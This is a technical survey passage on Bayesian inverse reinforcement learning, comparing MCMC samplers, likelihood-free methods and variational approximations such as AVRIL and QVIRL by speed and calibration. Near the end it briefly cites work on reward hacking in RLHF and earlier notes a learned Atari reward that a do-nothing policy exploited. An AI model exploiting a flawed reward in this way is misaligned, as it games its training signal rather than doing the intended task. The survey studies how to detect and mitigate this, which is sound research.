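Exact inference solves the decision problem for every candidate reward, including the many that the demonstrations make very unlikely. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) instead takes a random walk through the possible rewards. In the long run, the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability, so the visited rewards can be used to approximate the posterior. For example, if 30% of the visited rewards put a positive weight on speed, the posterior probability that this weight is positive is about 30%.

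### PolicyWalk

The original sampler for rewards is PolicyWalk, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). It gives each state its own reward, restricts the rewards to a grid of values, and proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a random reward function and compute its optimal policy π.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function on the grid.
3. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under the proposed reward. With the policy fixed, this only requires solving linear equations.
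4. If some action now beats the one π prescribes, repair π with policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching each state to its best action. The old policy is usually almost right, so a few rounds are enough.
5. Divide the posterior probability of the proposed reward by that of the current one. Move to the proposed reward with a probability equal to this ratio, or always if the ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise stay, and record the current reward again.
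6. Return to step 2.

Suppose a driver turns right three times and left once at the same junction. Turning left gives an immediate reward of 2. Turning right gives an unknown reward x one step later, which is worth 0.9x if γ = 0.9. The driver is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, and the prior probability of x halves each time x increases by 1.

| x | Q-value of turning right | Chance of turning right | Probability of the four choices | Multiplied by prior weight (1, ½, ¼) |
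|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.40 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.80 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.96 | 0.035 | 0.009 |

The walk is at x = 2, where the best policy is to turn left, and the proposal is x = 3. Turning right is now worth 2.7, more than the 2 for turning left, so the sampler repairs the policy. The ratio is 0.051/0.039 = 1.32, and the walk moves to 3. The next proposal is x = 4. The policy needs no repair, but the ratio is only 0.17. The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1, gets 0.6, and stays at 3, which it records a second time. If 2, 3 and 4 were the only possible values, a long walk would spend 39%, 52% and 9% of its steps on them, matching the exact posterior. (A proposed step off either end counts as a refusal.)

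The formula in Ramachandran and Amir's paper differs from this calculation by treating the sum over actions in the Boltzmann formula as a constant, although the sum depends on the reward. In the junction example, each extra unit of x would then make the observed choices about 220 times more likely, without limit, even though the driver once turned left. Later samplers keep the sum, which is easy to compute for a handful of actions. When the demonstrator model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, the acceptance ratio contains a much harder sum.

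Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. The demonstrations came from two agents, a learner stopped shortly before it reached the optimal policy and a planner that looked a fixed number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk's estimates were much closer to the true rewards than those of an earlier algorithm that gives a point estimate. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that finding the policy that is best on average over the posterior takes only one more planning call. A fixed policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so this policy is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward.

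Their guarantee on the length of the walk is weaker than it looks. With a uniform prior and N states, the number of steps needed grows as N², provided the largest possible reward shrinks as 1/N. They consider this condition harmless because the rewards can be scaled up again afterwards. But with β unchanged, rewards this small make the demonstrator's choices almost random, and the proof relies on the demonstrations changing the log posterior by no more than a constant. Raising β to compensate makes the bound grow exponentially with N.

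### The number of planning calls

A walk with small steps produces nearly identical rewards, while one with large steps has most of its proposals rejected, so either way it takes many steps to get each effectively independent sample. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) collected a million PolicyWalk samples for a grid of just nine cells.

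In a video game, each planning call requires training an agent. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, estimate that one ordinary posterior sample for an Atari game takes more than ten hours on a graphics processor. At ten hours per step, a walk of 200,000 steps, the length they used with their own faster method, would take about 230 years. Running many walks in parallel wouldn't solve the problem, because the early steps of each walk still depend on its starting point and have to be discarded. The 5,000 steps they discarded would take almost six years.

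Starting each planning call from the previous solution helps only moderately. The sampler in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does this with value iteration. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, Q-values lie between 0 and 100, and value iteration starting from zero needs about 920 sweeps to guarantee an error below 0.01. If the proposal changes each reward by at most 0.01, the old Q-values are off by at most 1, but starting from them still takes about 460 sweeps to guarantee the same accuracy.

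Michini and How (2012) instead reduced the work by concentrating computation on states close to the demonstrations, according to Bajgar and colleagues. Their sampler has the same inputs and outputs as PolicyWalk. However, it may give wrong Q-values for actions the demonstrator declined, because those values depend on states further away. A driver who stays on the main road may be avoiding a toll on the side road or may have no reason to go there, and a calculation that omits the side road can't distinguish the two. The posterior remains exact only if the omitted states have no effect on the Q-values used in the likelihood.

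More radical methods avoid planning during sampling or reduce the number of rewards that need it. In finite problems, sampling Q-values still converges to the exact posterior. Kernel-density and simulation methods estimate the likelihood, and become exact only in a limit that practical runs don't reach. Other methods target a different posterior because they use rankings as evidence or restrict the prior to a short list of rewards.

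### Sampling Q-values

ValueWalk, the method of Bajgar and colleagues, walks through Q-values and computes the reward from them. If an action has a Q-value of 5, the best Q-value at the next state is 4, and γ = 0.9, the reward must be 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. For all states and actions at once, this is

$$R=(I-\gamma \bar P_Q)\,Q$$

where the matrix P̄_Q gives the probability of moving from one state-action pair to the next under the policy that Q implies. The posterior over Q-values is then

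$$p(Q\mid\xi)\;\propto\;p_R(R)\,\det(I-\gamma\bar P_Q)\prod_t\frac{e^{\beta Q(s_t,a_t)}}{\sum_{a}e^{\beta Q(s_t,a)}}$$

The first factor is the prior for the reward, the determinant corrects for the change of variables from rewards to Q-values, and the product is the Boltzmann likelihood. None of these requires planning. The formula also has a usable gradient, which allows Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This form of MCMC uses the gradient to propose points that are far away but still probable. Bajgar and colleagues prove that the long-run distribution of the rewards computed along the walk is the exact posterior. In practice, they replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth approximation.

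They measured the seconds needed for each effectively independent sample on three grids:

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Better proposals account for a factor of 13, and working with Q-values accounts for the remaining factor of 24. On the smallest grid, the samples from the two methods did not differ significantly in statistical tests.

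That grid also shows what a full posterior adds to a point estimate. The demonstrator walks to a corner worth 10, where the episode ends. The posterior allows the corner's reward to be mildly negative, but only if other rewards are negative too, since the demonstrator might be going there to escape them. A point estimate can represent only one explanation, either that the demonstrator is seeking the corner's reward or that it is escaping negative rewards elsewhere.

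ValueWalk needs as many Q-values as there are rewards to infer. If a driving reward depends on only four weights, very few of the possible Q-functions correspond to a reward of that form, and a random proposal would almost never produce one. ValueWalk therefore can't readily take advantage of a simple reward, whereas PolicyWalk could by running its random walk over the four weights.

Bajgar and colleagues tested only the Boltzmann-rational model. The same rearrangement should also work for a demonstrator with the wrong discount factor or distorted transition probabilities, because their values still satisfy a Bellman equation. It wouldn't work for a demonstrator who looks a fixed number of steps ahead, because those values come from stopping the updates early and don't satisfy such an equation.

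With continuous states, ValueWalk samples the weights of a small neural network that outputs Q-values. It computes rewards only at chosen points and estimates the average over next states, sometimes from the single next state in the data, so its samples come from an approximate posterior. The largest test was Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with four actions, using a network with two hidden layers of 24 units. Training on the three control tasks took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for a variational method, which fits a simpler distribution. ValueWalk is still useful as a benchmark for faster methods.

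Researchers have continued to use both approaches. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses a form of MCMC that redraws some unknowns while holding the others fixed, and Bajgar and colleagues turned to variational inference the same year.

### Learning or simulating the likelihood

*Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces the Boltzmann formula with a likelihood estimated from earlier tasks. The method uses demonstrations from several training tasks with known rewards and a few from a new task. It estimates how likely a choice is under a candidate reward by averaging over the training data, giving more weight to similar choices made under similar rewards. It then samples from the resulting posterior without computing any Q-values.

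Suppose that drivers in the training data with a speed weight of 0 overtook 10% of the time, and those with a weight of 2 did so 90% of the time. A candidate weight of 1 is equally far from both, so the estimate is 50%. If overtaking becomes the better choice once the weight exceeds 0.5, the true figure is much higher, and only data from drivers with weights closer to 1 could correct the estimate. The method doesn't require a model of how demonstrators plan and could in principle account for a bias that they all share, but Mandyam and colleagues assume good demonstrators throughout.

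They prove that, as both datasets grow without limit, the posterior concentrates on rewards that explain the behaviour equally well, provided the training rewards cover the space of possible rewards. Their experiments used two to four training rewards. With 25 unknown rewards on a 5×5 grid, the posterior mean was right about the goal but wrong about some other cells. The method did better when the reward depended on a few features. In a simulated sepsis treatment task, they compressed the 46 measurements describing a patient, together with the treatment, into three features. With fewer than 1,000 demonstration samples, the inferred rewards generally led to better treatment policies than those from a variational method.

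Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) simulates behaviour and compares it with the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017) uses ABC when the observer has only a summary of the demonstrator's behaviour. In the paper's example, Alice prefers some kinds of scenery on her way to work, and the observer knows only how long the trip took. The exact likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of all routes with that duration.

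Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) solves the decision problem for a candidate reward, simulates trips and counts how many come within a threshold ε of the observed duration. If 200 of 1,000 simulated trips are close enough under one candidate and 50 of 1,000 under another, the first has four times the estimated likelihood. Because each candidate requires its own planning call, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski limit the number of candidates by fitting a smooth surface to the results so far and using it to choose the next one. On grids of up to 11×11 cells, with two or three reward parameters, they found no significant difference in accuracy between this method and the exact likelihood.

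With ε above zero, the posterior instead describes which rewards produce behaviour similar to the data. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski set ε to the smallest mismatch they expect the model to achieve, so ε is larger for a poor model. They also fitted a model of people searching computer menus, using only the time taken. When the item was in the menu, the model's average time was 980 milliseconds, close to the observed 970, but it made 3.1 eye movements where people made 2.2. Fitting to a summary such as time taken can hide this kind of error. An advantage of ABC is that it works with any demonstrator model that can be simulated, including a biased one.

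### Sampling the last layer of a reward network

Bayesian REX, the method of Brown and colleagues, learns from rankings. Its inputs are demonstrations and judgements about which of two demonstrations is better. If R(τ) is the total reward of demonstration τ, the model's probability that someone prefers τ₂ to τ₁ is

$$\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_2)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)}+e^{\beta R(\tau_2)}}$$

Comparing two recorded demonstrations requires adding up the rewards along each, but no planning. To make sampling fast, Brown and colleagues first train a neural network on the rankings and on side tasks such as predicting the next screen. They then freeze all but the last layer, so the reward is a weighted sum of 64 learned features and MCMC samples only the weights. They sum each demonstration's features only once, so evaluating a new proposal with 12 demonstrations takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications.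 A laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

In five Atari games, agents trained on the posterior mean reward scored higher than the best demonstration. In Breakout, they averaged 391 points, while the best demonstration scored 32. The rankings of the demonstrations came from the true game scores, so these results don't show how well the method works when people make mistakes in ranking.

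The posterior also helped to detect some faulty rewards. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had a higher predicted return than any properly trained policy, apparently because the learned reward favoured long games. But its 5th-percentile return under the posterior was −1,557, compared with 32 for the best of the trained policies. In Breakout, comparing 5th percentiles was misleading. A policy that scored 401 points had a 5th percentile of −370, while one that never released the ball and scored nothing had 1. Adding one ranked game from each policy corrected the order.

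Bayesian REX wouldn't recover the posterior that PolicyWalk targets even with perfect sampling, because it conditions on rankings and sampling can't restore a feature that the frozen layers have lost. It also doesn't use the demonstrator's planner, so it can't learn about the reward from planning biases, as Chan and colleagues found was possible. A misjudged ranking can still mislead it. In small grids where ordinary Bayesian inference was possible, Bayesian REX did about as well with ten ranked random demonstrations as the ordinary method did with ten optimal ones. With only two demonstrations, the ordinary method did far better.

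### Scoring a short list

The crudest approach is to write down a few candidate rewards and apply Bayes' rule to those alone. It requires one planning call per candidate, so it is feasible even when each call takes hours. If the planning is accurate, the result is the exact posterior for a prior that assigns zero probability to all other rewards.

With simulated demonstrators, the experimenter can make sure that the true reward is on the list of candidate rewards. The scores then measure how well the demonstrations separate the true reward from the chosen alternatives, not how well an observer could find it among all possible rewards. The log loss also depends on how different the candidates are and on how many there are. Before any data, it is 4.16 for 64 candidates and 1.39 for four. A test with four candidate rewards in a driving simulator has these limits.

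With people, the true reward may be missing from the list, and more data will then make the observer confident in a wrong answer. Suppose x is really 3 in the junction example but the list contains only 2 and 4. After 100 choices, the evidence will typically favour 4 over 2 by about ten million to one. The observer cannot tell from these odds that 3 would fit better.

### Choosing the next demonstration

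A learner can also use posterior samples to choose which demonstration to request next. An earlier rule was to start the demonstrator wherever their actions were hardest to predict. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail completely. In one of the paper's grids, a "jail" cell has no way out and all actions there are equally good. The demonstrator therefore acts randomly in the jail, and a learner following the rule keeps requesting demonstrations from there and learns nothing.

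They propose two alternatives, both based on expected information gain. Reward-EIG chooses the starting state whose demonstration should reveal the most about the reward, which amounts to minimising the expected log loss. PAC-EIG chooses starting states for what their demonstrations should reveal about where the learner's current policy makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward. It uses posterior samples of the Q-values to simulate possible demonstrations from each starting state and estimates how much they would reveal. The aim is a policy whose total reward is, with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, less than ε below the optimum.

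Bajgar and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations PAC-EIG needs, the first such guarantee for active learning from imperfect demonstrators. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is about 1.5 trillion. In their experiments on 10×10 grids, a variant, which gives more weight to states that the learner's policy visits often, reached this standard within 50 single-action demonstrations. Plain PAC-EIG, to which the proof applies, did about as well as Reward-EIG and the earlier risk-aware method of Brown and colleagues.

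The guarantee also depends on the posterior being right. It assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a known β, and 1 − δ is a probability under the observer's posterior. If the demonstrator is biased or the sampler mixes poorly, a policy could therefore meet the standard under the computed posterior but perform badly. All the experiments used finite grids, and Bajgar and colleagues leave continuous problems to future work.

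## Fitting a simpler distribution to the posterior

Variational inference replaces a sampler's random walk with optimisation. It picks a family of simple distributions, such as all Gaussians, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. This is usually far faster than sampling, which is why variational methods have been able to scale Bayesian reward learning to Atari games and language models. However, the choice of family limits how accurate the approximation can be, and the result also depends on how closeness is measured.

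### Turning inference into optimisation

Variational methods usually measure closeness by the KL divergence from the approximation q to the exact posterior. Nobody can compute this divergence directly without knowing the posterior, but Bayes' rule gives a way around the problem:

$$\log P(\xi)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log P(\xi\mid\theta)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior})}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{posterior})$$

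The left side doesn't depend on q, so raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) lowers the last term by the same amount. The ELBO contains only the likelihood, the prior and q. Its first term favours rewards that explain the demonstration, and its second term penalises moving away from the prior.

The hand-worked example from the start, where θ is 0, 1 or 2 and the demonstrator takes action 1 once, shows the trade-off:

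| Probabilities that q gives to θ = 0, 1, 2 | Expected log likelihood | Divergence from prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 (the prior) | −0.378 | 0 | −0.378 |
| 0.24, 0.35, 0.42 (the exact posterior) | −0.325 | 0.026 | −0.351 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | −0.221 | 0.297 | −0.518 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −0.127 | 1.099 | −1.226 |

Putting all the probability on θ = 2 explains the action best but moves furthest from the prior. The exact posterior always has the highest ELBO. In realistic problems, the family rarely contains the exact posterior, so the search returns the member with the highest ELBO.

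This search minimizes the divergence from q to the posterior, whereas the approximation gap is the divergence from the posterior to q. As a result, a variational method can be badly overconfident even when the optimization succeeds perfectly. Suppose the exact posterior for two rewards is Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, because the demonstrations determine the difference between the rewards much better than their sum. If q is a mean-field Gaussian, a common choice that allows no correlations, the ELBO is highest when both standard deviations are 0.44, less than half the correct value. The approximation gap is then 3.43, whereas setting both standard deviations to 1 would give a gap of only 0.83.

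To raise the ELBO in reward learning, an optimiser draws rewards from q, computes how well they explain the demonstrations, and adjusts q accordingly. Each drawn reward needs its own Q-values, so the optimiser must still solve a planning problem for every draw. It must also compute how the Q-values would change if the reward changed slightly, which means differentiating through the whole planning computation.

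### AVRIL: two networks and a soft constraint

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid planning by learning the rewards and the Q-values side by side. (This is Alex Chan, not the Chan of the experiments on biased demonstrators.) Their method, Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), uses two neural networks. A reward encoder gives a mean and a variance for the reward in each situation, and a Q-network gives one Q-value for each action. For every demonstrated step from state s and action a to the next state s′ and action a′, training maximises

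$$\log\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,\text{prior}\bigr)+\lambda\log q\bigl(Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')\mid s,a\bigr)$$

The first term makes the Q-network predict the demonstrator's actions. The second keeps the encoder's reward distribution close to the prior. The third turns the Bellman equation into a soft constraint. The Q-network implies a reward of Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′), and the term is large if the encoder's distribution gives that reward high probability. The weight λ sets the strength of this constraint between the two networks.

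Training AVRIL requires only recorded demonstrations, not a simulator or the transition probabilities. That suits medicine, where researchers can't let a half-trained policy treat patients. Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on daily intensive care records. The first task was to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator, and the second was to predict both ventilation and antibiotics. AVRIL had the highest accuracy and average precision on both tasks, but the margins were small. On the ventilator task, it scored 0.917 and the best competing method 0.920 on another measure, for which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

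The learned reward looked medically sensible. For an otherwise average patient, the reward for ventilation rose as blood oxygen fell, and in a simpler linear version, blood pressure had the largest weight. A policy trained from scratch on the learned reward did almost as well as AVRIL's own policy. These results don't test AVRIL's uncertainty estimates, because the doctors' true reward is unknown and the accuracy figures come from the Q-network, which has no error bars.

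AVRIL performed as well as the demonstrator in three simulated control tasks (balancing a pole, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a spacecraft) with at most 15 trajectories. It sometimes reached that level more slowly than methods that only imitate.

### Why one Q-function gives too little uncertainty

Chan and van der Schaar themselves call it "theoretically suspect" to optimise one policy alongside a distribution over rewards. Each reward function has its own Q-values, so a distribution over rewards should come with a distribution over Q-values. *X-KD* (2026), which uses AVRIL to train one language model on another's outputs, identifies the same problem in the objective. The likelihood of the demonstrations depends on the reward in the ELBO, but AVRIL computes it from the Q-network alone and relies on the soft constraint to link the Q-values to the reward.

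A short calculation shows what this does to the uncertainty. Take a standard normal prior for the reward, and suppose the encoder's mean matches the reward implied by the Q-network, as Chan and van der Schaar assume in their own analysis. The parts of the objective that involve the encoder's variance v are then

$$\tfrac12(\log v-v)-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\log v$$

which is largest at v = 1 − λ. With λ = 0.2, the variance settles at 0.8 after one demonstration and also after a million, because every extra step adds the same terms again. If λ is 1 or more, there is no maximum and the variance shrinks towards zero. A real posterior narrows as evidence arrives. Here the setting of λ determines the width.

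The original AVRIL method updates rewards only where it has data, so its reward uncertainty could be highest where the demonstrator has rarely been even if the size of the uncertainty is wrong everywhere. The AVRIL paper includes a gridworld figure with this pattern as a sign that the method works, but the figure may be weaker evidence than the paper suggests.

In their 2024 paper on ValueWalk, Bajgar and colleagues tested AVRIL on a nine-state grid with a goal in the corner and an obstacle worth −30. AVRIL's posterior was so narrow that the true rewards of both were extremely unlikely under it. AVRIL also learned nothing about the obstacle, because the demonstrator had avoided it. Giving AVRIL the transition probabilities fixed this second problem.

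The control tasks showed similar overconfidence. With a single Lunar Lander trajectory, AVRIL's average log probability for the demonstrator's held-out actions was about −10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.00005 in a choice among four actions. Its predictions also tended to become less certain with more trajectories, whereas a Bayesian observer's would normally become more certain. Bajgar and colleagues interpreted this as overfitting on small datasets.

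These critics were promoting a rival method, so a test from another group would be valuable. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) compares the group's own method with a Bayesian baseline, for which it cites AVRIL among others. On a 5×5 grid where one goal gave a reliable reward and another a random one, the baseline roughly recovered the average rewards, apart from some spurious high values in a corner, but missed the variance of the random reward.

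This isn't evidence about calibration, though, because the variance in question is randomness in the reward itself, while a posterior represents the observer's uncertainty. The baseline's model assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who responds only to expected rewards, so the variance couldn't have been recovered even from the exact posterior under that model. The demonstrator in this experiment avoided risk, which the model doesn't allow for.

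### QVIRL: a distribution over Q-values

Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, approximates the posterior with a joint Gaussian over the optimal Q-values of all states and actions, and derives the rewards from those Q-values. In small environments, it can store the means and covariances directly. In large ones, a neural network gives each state-action pair a mean, a standard deviation and a position in an abstract space, where pairs close together have highly correlated Q-values.

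A small example shows how the method gets from there to a reward. An action has a Q-value with mean 5 and leads to a state with two further actions, whose Q-values have means 4 and 3. All three standard deviations are 2, every correlation is 0.5, and γ = 0.9. A single Q-function fixed at these means would imply a reward of exactly 1.4, as in the ValueWalk example. QVIRL proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the distribution of the best Q-value at the next state. The maximum of two Gaussians isn't Gaussian, but a method that Charles Clark published in 1961 gives its exact mean and variance. Here the mean is 4.40, because the second action sometimes turns out to be the better one, and the standard deviation is 1.86.
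2. It treats this maximum as Gaussian. With more actions, it adds them one at a time and repeats the approximation.
3. It applies the Bellman equation. The mean reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4.40 = 1.04. The variance is the first Q-value's variance plus γ² times that of the maximum, minus 2γ times their covariance, which gives a standard deviation of 1.79.

If QVIRL ignored the correlations between the three Q-values, the standard deviation of the reward would change to 2.51. A simpler variant uses only the Q-value distribution of the action with the highest mean. Here, that would give a mean of 4 for the next state's value and overestimate the reward by 0.36. Bajgar and colleagues found that this variant works well in most cases and recommend starting with it when implementing the method.

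Calculating the probability of the demonstrator's actions requires another approximation, because it must be averaged over uncertain Q-values. QVIRL uses a formula that shrinks the differences between Q-values more when they are more uncertain. In the example, with β = 2, a demonstrator at the second state would choose the better action 88% of the time if the Q-values were known to be 4 and 3. Allowing for the uncertainty lowers this to 70%. In a comparison with 10,000 random draws, the formula was reasonably accurate, though less so for weakly correlated Q-values.

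Training maximises the logarithm of these averaged probabilities, minus the divergence of the reward distribution from its prior. Bajgar and colleagues describe this objective as similar to the ELBO, but the ELBO averages the logarithms instead. Suppose a demonstrator with β = 2 chooses between two actions that both end the episode, and over 100 episodes takes each action 50 times. The two rewards must be almost equal, and with standard normal priors the exact posterior for their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.10. QVIRL's objective is instead highest when the reward distribution stays equal to the prior, which gives the difference a standard deviation of 1.41. The prior already predicts a 50–50 split on average, so narrowing the distribution would not improve the fit. With many observations of the same choice, QVIRL can therefore be far too uncertain.

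### The calibration test

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL and AVRIL on 100 random 8×8 gridworlds, using 5,000 samples from ValueWalk as the reference posterior. Each state's reward came from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 3, which was also the observer's prior. The demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational with β = 2 and gave five demonstrations of five steps each. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave AVRIL the transition probabilities and chose the λ that brought it closest to the reference on ten separate gridworlds.

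A 90% interval is a range that holds 90% of the posterior probability. If the posterior is well calibrated, about 90% of such intervals contain the true value. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
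| Log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Return of the policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
| Return of a risk-averse policy | 75.8 | 66.9 | 36.7 |

AVRIL is severely overconfident, and the policy for its mean reward does worse than random behaviour. The outcome also depends heavily on λ. In a separate 3×3 test, λ = 0.2 left five of the nine rewards with standard deviations below 0.2, compared with 40 to 64 in the reference. Raising λ to 0.5 reduced nearly all the standard deviations to almost zero, and lowering it to 0.1 roughly restored the prior. The pattern is the same as in the calculation above, though the thresholds differ because this version applies the constraint to every state and action.

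QVIRL's near-perfect calibration is weak evidence that it learned from the demonstrations. The prior was the distribution that generated the rewards, so an observer who ignored the demonstrations would also have been perfectly calibrated, with a log density of about −2.52. Judging by their size, the log densities in the table are averages over single states. On that scale, after 25 observed actions, the exact posterior's log density was only 0.09 higher than the prior's and QVIRL's was 0.08 higher, while AVRIL's was 5.05 lower. QVIRL's smaller distance from the reference and its return of 70.8 are stronger evidence, and show that it extracted most of the available information.

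The approximation gap, which is the difference in log density between ValueWalk and the approximation, matters when comparing demonstrators. It is about 0.005 per state for QVIRL, which is within the statistical error, and 5.14 for AVRIL. If one demonstrator's choices were worth 0.09 per state and another's 0.06, QVIRL might detect the difference, but with AVRIL a change of less than 1% in the gap could reverse the ranking.

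However, scores for single states can't show whether QVIRL gets the correlations between rewards right, and a policy's total reward depends on many states at once. Bajgar and colleagues also scored each risk-averse policy by its average return in the worst 10% of cases under the reference posterior. ValueWalk's policy scored 62.1 and QVIRL's 49.7. Errors in these correlations may partly explain QVIRL's lower score. Also, with 25 choices spread over 64 states in this test, the demonstrator rarely faced the same decision often enough for the flaw in QVIRL's objective to show.

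### Larger environments without a reference

Bigger environments have no reference posterior, so Bajgar and colleagues instead measured how well a policy based on the inference performs, how much probability the method gives to the demonstrator's held-out actions, and how useful its uncertainty is for choosing new demonstrations.

The QVIRL experiments used Lunar Lander again, along with Highway, a driving simulator. The Highway driver sees the positions and speeds of its own car and the four nearest ones, and can change lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The reward favours speed and the right-hand lane and penalises crashes. In both environments, QVIRL reached the demonstrator's level with fewer trajectories than AVRIL, behavioural cloning (which copies actions) and IQ-Learn (which learns a single Q-function), and its results varied less between runs. It also predicted held-out actions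 well after one trajectory, when the other methods were still overfitting. All the methods eventually reached the demonstrator's level, with 15 trajectories in Lunar Lander and only three in Highway.

On two Atari games, the methods learned from 20 demonstrations and saw only the pixels on the screen:

| Method | Pong: return | Pong: log likelihood | Space Invaders: return | Space Invaders: log likelihood |
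|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

QVIRL played about as well as IQ-Learn and predicted held-out actions much better than any other method. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders, both less than the ten hours Brown and colleagues estimated for a single ordinary posterior sample.

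But the log likelihoods are poor in absolute terms. Each game has six useful actions, so guessing uniformly would score −1.79 per action. If the table shows averages per action, as seems likely from the size of the numbers, QVIRL's predictions were worse than uniform guessing in both games, and much worse in Space Invaders. A method can still play well with such predictions, because it only needs to rank the actions correctly. But well-calibrated uncertainty about the Q-values should have prevented such confident mistakes, at least if the demonstrator model was right. So the good calibration on gridworlds apparently didn't carry over to Atari.

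The comparison with the other methods also favours QVIRL somewhat. QVIRL averages over uncertain Q-values, which pulls its predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1 and reduces the penalty for wrong predictions. Its training objective also uses these averaged probabilities directly. The other methods are scored on single estimates. A better score on held-out actions therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better posterior over rewards.

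It isn't entirely clear what the correct posterior would be in these environments. Bayes' rule fixes the balance between the likelihood and the prior, but the version of QVIRL for continuous states and images computes the prior term on small batches and multiplies it by a weight the user chooses. The width of the fitted posterior depends on this weight. In Lunar Lander and Highway, training also adjusts the prior, including its overall scale.

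Active learning provides more direct evidence that the uncertainty is useful. In the gridworlds, the learner used the Reward-EIG rule to choose where each new demonstration should start. Over 30 choices, it did nearly as well with QVIRL's posterior as with ValueWalk's, but with AVRIL's it stopped improving after ten, as one might expect if the width of that posterior hardly changes with more data. In Lunar Lander, choosing with QVIRL clearly beat choosing at random. Choosing well requires the posterior to be wider in the right places, but it could still be too wide or too narrow overall.

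All these demonstrators were simulated and Boltzmann-rational, and QVIRL used the same β that generated their actions. In a separate gridworld experiment, Bajgar and colleagues gave it the wrong β. Slightly underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it, as Ghosal and colleagues also found using exact inference. With few demonstrations, an underestimate even worked better than the true value. Bajgar and colleagues didn't try demonstrators with other biases, and nobody outside their group appears to have tested QVIRL yet.

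### Language models

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) applies variational reward inference to language models. It treats writing as a decision problem in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). It extends AVRIL's objective so that training can also use pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

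Cai and colleagues' reward models gave the preferred answer a higher score more often than the standard method's did, on three datasets and with two small base models. The improvement ranged from 0.25 to 7.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning a model on these rewards sometimes brought only a tiny benefit. On helpfulness, 97% of comparisons with the standard method were ties. They didn't test calibration. Their method still has a single Q-function, so AVRIL's problem with the width of the posterior should remain.

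Most other work on language models avoids planning by learning from comparisons between complete answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the ELBO to fit a reward model with sparse, non-negative components, which are intended to make the model harder to exploit. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses example comparisons to infer a distribution over the probability that one answer is preferred to another. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. One of them is the Laplace approximation, which centers a Gaussian on the most probable reward and matches its width to the curvature of the log posterior there.

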